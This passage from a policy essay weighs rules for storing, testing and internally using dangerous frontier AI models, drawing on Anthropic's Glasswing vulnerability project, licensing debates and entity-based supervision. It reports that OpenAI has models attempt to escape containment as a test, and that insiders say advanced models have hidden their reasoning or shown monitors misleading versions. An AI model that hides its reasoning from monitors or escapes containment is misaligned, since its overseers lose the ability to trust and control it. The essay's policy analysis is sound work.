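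VulnCheck's count makes the project look worse than it was. Most of the 37,966 findings are probably still unchecked, since Anthropic said in October that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The record also leaves out flaws that partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than the whole record shows.

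Anthropic claims that 94.2% of the findings that outside firms reviewed were real. In the notes to its record, Anthropic (2026) explains that this share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. This makes it a generous measure of quality, because it can stay high while the number of useful repairs hardly increases.

Some critics doubt that the model was special. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of publishing details. VulnCheck points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, but that number could be low either because the flaws were harmless or because defenders fixed them first. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's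 simulated attacks from start to finish. It also reports that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model, though this comparison is rough because the two searches covered different versions.

Glasswing is good evidence that a deletion order in April would have deprived defenders of something valuable. It is weaker evidence for keeping a model strictly internal. The partners could find flaws in their own products only because Anthropic gave them access, which is an external transfer. Work by Anthropic's own staff yielded far fewer verified flaws and, so far, few repairs.

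Sharing a model also has drawbacks. Security executive Justin Beals warns in SiliconANGLE (2026) that organisations with access to such a model become "high-value targets". In this case partners used the model as a service, so a hacked partner would more likely have exposed its account than the weights. Quartz (2026) reports that Rep. Josh Gottheimer objected to contract terms that could stop participants from warning others about urgent flaws.

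Another reason to keep dangerous models is safety research. OpenAI says it now has teams of its strongest models try to escape the systems that contain them. A company that had to delete those models would be testing its containment with weaker attackers than it expects to face.

Supporters of strict limits can answer that almost any use of a model can be presented as research, and that defenders can do a lot with public models. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though they were fixing their own code, which is faster than persuading volunteers to accept a fix. These arguments have some force, but they justify a narrow exception for research more than a ban. Such an exception could specify the staff, the purpose and an end date.

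### Learning too late, or choosing not to learn

A ban that took effect immediately would apply to developers before they could know what their model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous traits will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that a model's capabilities may not be settled until training ends. A grace period for testing and reporting would answer most of this objection.

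A harder objection to answer is that a company might choose not to find out whether its model has dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law covering only models with proven dangerous capabilities would give developers a "perverse" incentive not to investigate or disclose those capabilities.

The size of this incentive depends on the rule. In another invented example, a company's managers think there is a 20% chance that their model, which is worth $1 billion to them, has a dangerous capability.

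- If a bad test result means **deletion**, testing has an expected cost of 20% of $1 billion, or $200 million.
- If it means **better security** at a price of $50 million, the expected cost is $10 million.

The law could require every large developer to test. Suppose inspectors would catch one in ten of the companies that skipped the test. To make skipping unprofitable, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion under the deletion rule, but only $100 million under the security rule. California's current maximum is $1 million per violation. The example exaggerates the problem, because companies also test out of fear of accidents, lawsuits and bad publicity, but a milder consequence does make it much easier to get companies to test honestly.

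Setting conditions on how a company tests is different from penalizing it for what it finds. OpenAI writes that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It says these precautions slow its releases, but it has not stopped testing. This suggests that a law could require similar precautions in version B without ending the tests.

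Strict limits on internal use could also hasten release, because a company that may sell its model but not use it internally has a reason to sell it sooner, perhaps before its safeguards are ready. If Anthropic had faced that choice in April, attackers could have had access to the model while Microsoft was still working through the first SharePoint flaws. Making the rules on release at least as strict as those on internal use would address this problem. A rule like Brinton's, which allows a model to be used in AI research only if it has been publicly released, would need to be paired with release rules of this kind.

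### Rivals abroad

An American law would not bind a laboratory in China. Ball and Ramakrishnan seriously doubt that limits on possession would work for long without close coordination between governments. If a rival reaches the same capability anyway, the country with the stricter law may have slowed its own defenders for nothing.

This is a serious objection to limits on internal use. If rivals are 6 to 12 months behind, as Anthropic thought in June, a single 135-day suspension under the FRONTIER Act would use up between a third and three quarters of a company's lead. Brinton thinks his own rule would still leave the United States ahead of China, but he does not calculate this.

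The objection hardly applies to security requirements, however. Stealing the weights is one of the quickest ways for a foreign rival to catch up, so a duty to guard them protects the country's lead. Deleting the idle model in version A wouldn't give up any national advantage either, unless the company might want to use it later.

### Licences that entrench large firms or the state

Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, written in response to Mythos, calls licensing "too deep a concentration of power". He doubts that one agency could understand every risk of a general technology, and he expects both the AI industry and its opponents to pressure the agency. He also rejects government ownership, partly because up to half of the researchers at leading laboratories are foreigners, whom a state project might not be able to employ. Ball helped to write the Trump administration's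 AI plan and has since joined OpenAI, which would be subject to licensing.

Leicht fears that state control might become permanent. Governments could not stop some earlier technologies, such as encryption, from spreading, but a government could use the strongest AI models to monitor everyone else's AI development and widen its own lead.

The usual reply is that the alternative to a licence may be worse. Sriram Krishnan, then leaving his post as a White House adviser, said that President Trump would never accept an agency that required "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out". Zvi, in *AI #176 Part 2*, responds that without such an agency, companies face secret decisions that depend on the whims of whoever is in power. The June order against Fable 5 supports him, because a published rule with deadlines and a right of appeal would have protected Anthropic better than a letter with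 90 minutes' notice.

High thresholds also limit the burden on small firms. Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, notes that the heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act apply only to companies with very large revenue and spending, although he had not yet read the whole bill. Thresholds do not limit the state's power. To do that, Leicht suggests dividing oversight between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and Congress, and between government and outside bodies. Ball would rely on private organisations to verify companies' claims. Both ideas would suit a duty to report and secure a model better than a licensing requirement, because an inspector who can only check and publish has less power to abuse than an official who can refuse permission.

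### Supervising the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation as a way around several of these objections. The law would apply to companies based on their own characteristics, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. A regulator would then examine everything a covered company does that carries frontier risk, including how it trains, tests, guards and uses its models.

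They compare regulating internal models to regulating banks. A regulator can approve a medicine as a product because the pill stays the same after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can suddenly become dangerous if something goes wrong elsewhere in the bank, so regulators supervise the whole institution. An internal model is more like a bank's products because its risks depend on the staff, tools and other models around it.

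They also think computing thresholds are a poor guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer, and a smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and programming, but its training almost certainly used far fewer than 10^26 operations. A law based only on training compute would miss a model like that, and might also miss an efficient model that another AI had helped to design.

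This approach avoids the problem of defining when a modified model becomes a new one. A company would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was "training, storing, or deploying". Because the list includes storage, the report would cover version A as well as B and C. Coverage depends on spending, so a laboratory could not escape by having no revenue, as it can under California's law.

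It also partly weakens the incentive not to test. The company is supervised whether or not it finds anything, so it can't avoid regulation by not looking. But if a bad result still led to deletion, the managers in the example above would have the same $200 million reason not to test. The incentive therefore depends on how severe the consequences are, which Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open. Their options range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face.

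Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two weaknesses in their own proposal. Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries, although courts already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be obvious. More seriously, a small firm behind the frontier could hold a dangerous model without being covered by the law. Basing coverage on yearly spending would also leave a gap specific to retention, because a company that trained a dangerous model and then cut its budget would drop out of supervision while it still had the weights. Legislators could close that gap by supervising a company for as long as it holds any model it trained while covered.

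### Which arguments apply to storage, testing and use

The arguments have very different force in the three versions of the test case.

| Argument | Version A: storage | Version B: internal testing | Version C: research by 500 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders bear the risk | Only through theft | Strong if the model has tools | Strong |
| Release rules reward secrecy | Weak, because an idle model earns nothing | Weak | Strong, because the company gains a research lead |
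| Nobody can undo a theft | Applies, though offline storage lowers the risk | Applies | Strongest, with the most people and machines involved |
| Private power | Weak until someone runs the model | Weak | Strong |
| Stored weights harm no one | Strong against a ban, weak against security duties | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Defenders and researchers need the model | Weak unless someone plans to use it | Strong | Strong for defence, weaker for ordinary product research |
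| Developers learn of a capability late | Strong against an immediate ban | Strong against limits on testing | Weak, because tests can come first |
| Limits discourage testing or hasten release | Strong if a bad result means deletion | Strong if a bad result means deletion | Strong if release has lighter rules |
| Rivals abroad | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Licences entrench firms or the state | Applies to any licence | Applies to any licence | Applies to any licence |

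The arguments on both sides are strongest in version C, because it poses the most risk to outsiders and a limit there would do the most harm to the company and perhaps its country. Less is at stake either way in version A, so a modest duty to report and secure the weights is fairly easy to justify, but a deletion order is hard to justify unless the files are clearly at risk.

### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

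Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Nobody knows how likely theft is, how much testing a strict law would discourage, or whether Glasswing prevented any serious attacks. Insiders also disagree about whether companies can keep control of their own models. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), relaying Axios's anonymous sources, reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them. The case for limits on internal use would be much stronger if independent evaluators confirmed this, though stored and tested models would look safer if they found that monitoring works.

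Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. People differ on how much risk a company may impose on strangers without their consent, whether they would rather trust a private company or a government with a powerful model, and how sure officials must be before they stop a company.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic has reportedly circulated illustrates the last of these. According to Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the Commerce Secretary could halt training only by proving to one federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin complains that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year might not be enough to halt training. Someone who worries more about governments abusing such a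 power could find the 10% estimate credible and still want the court to have the final say.
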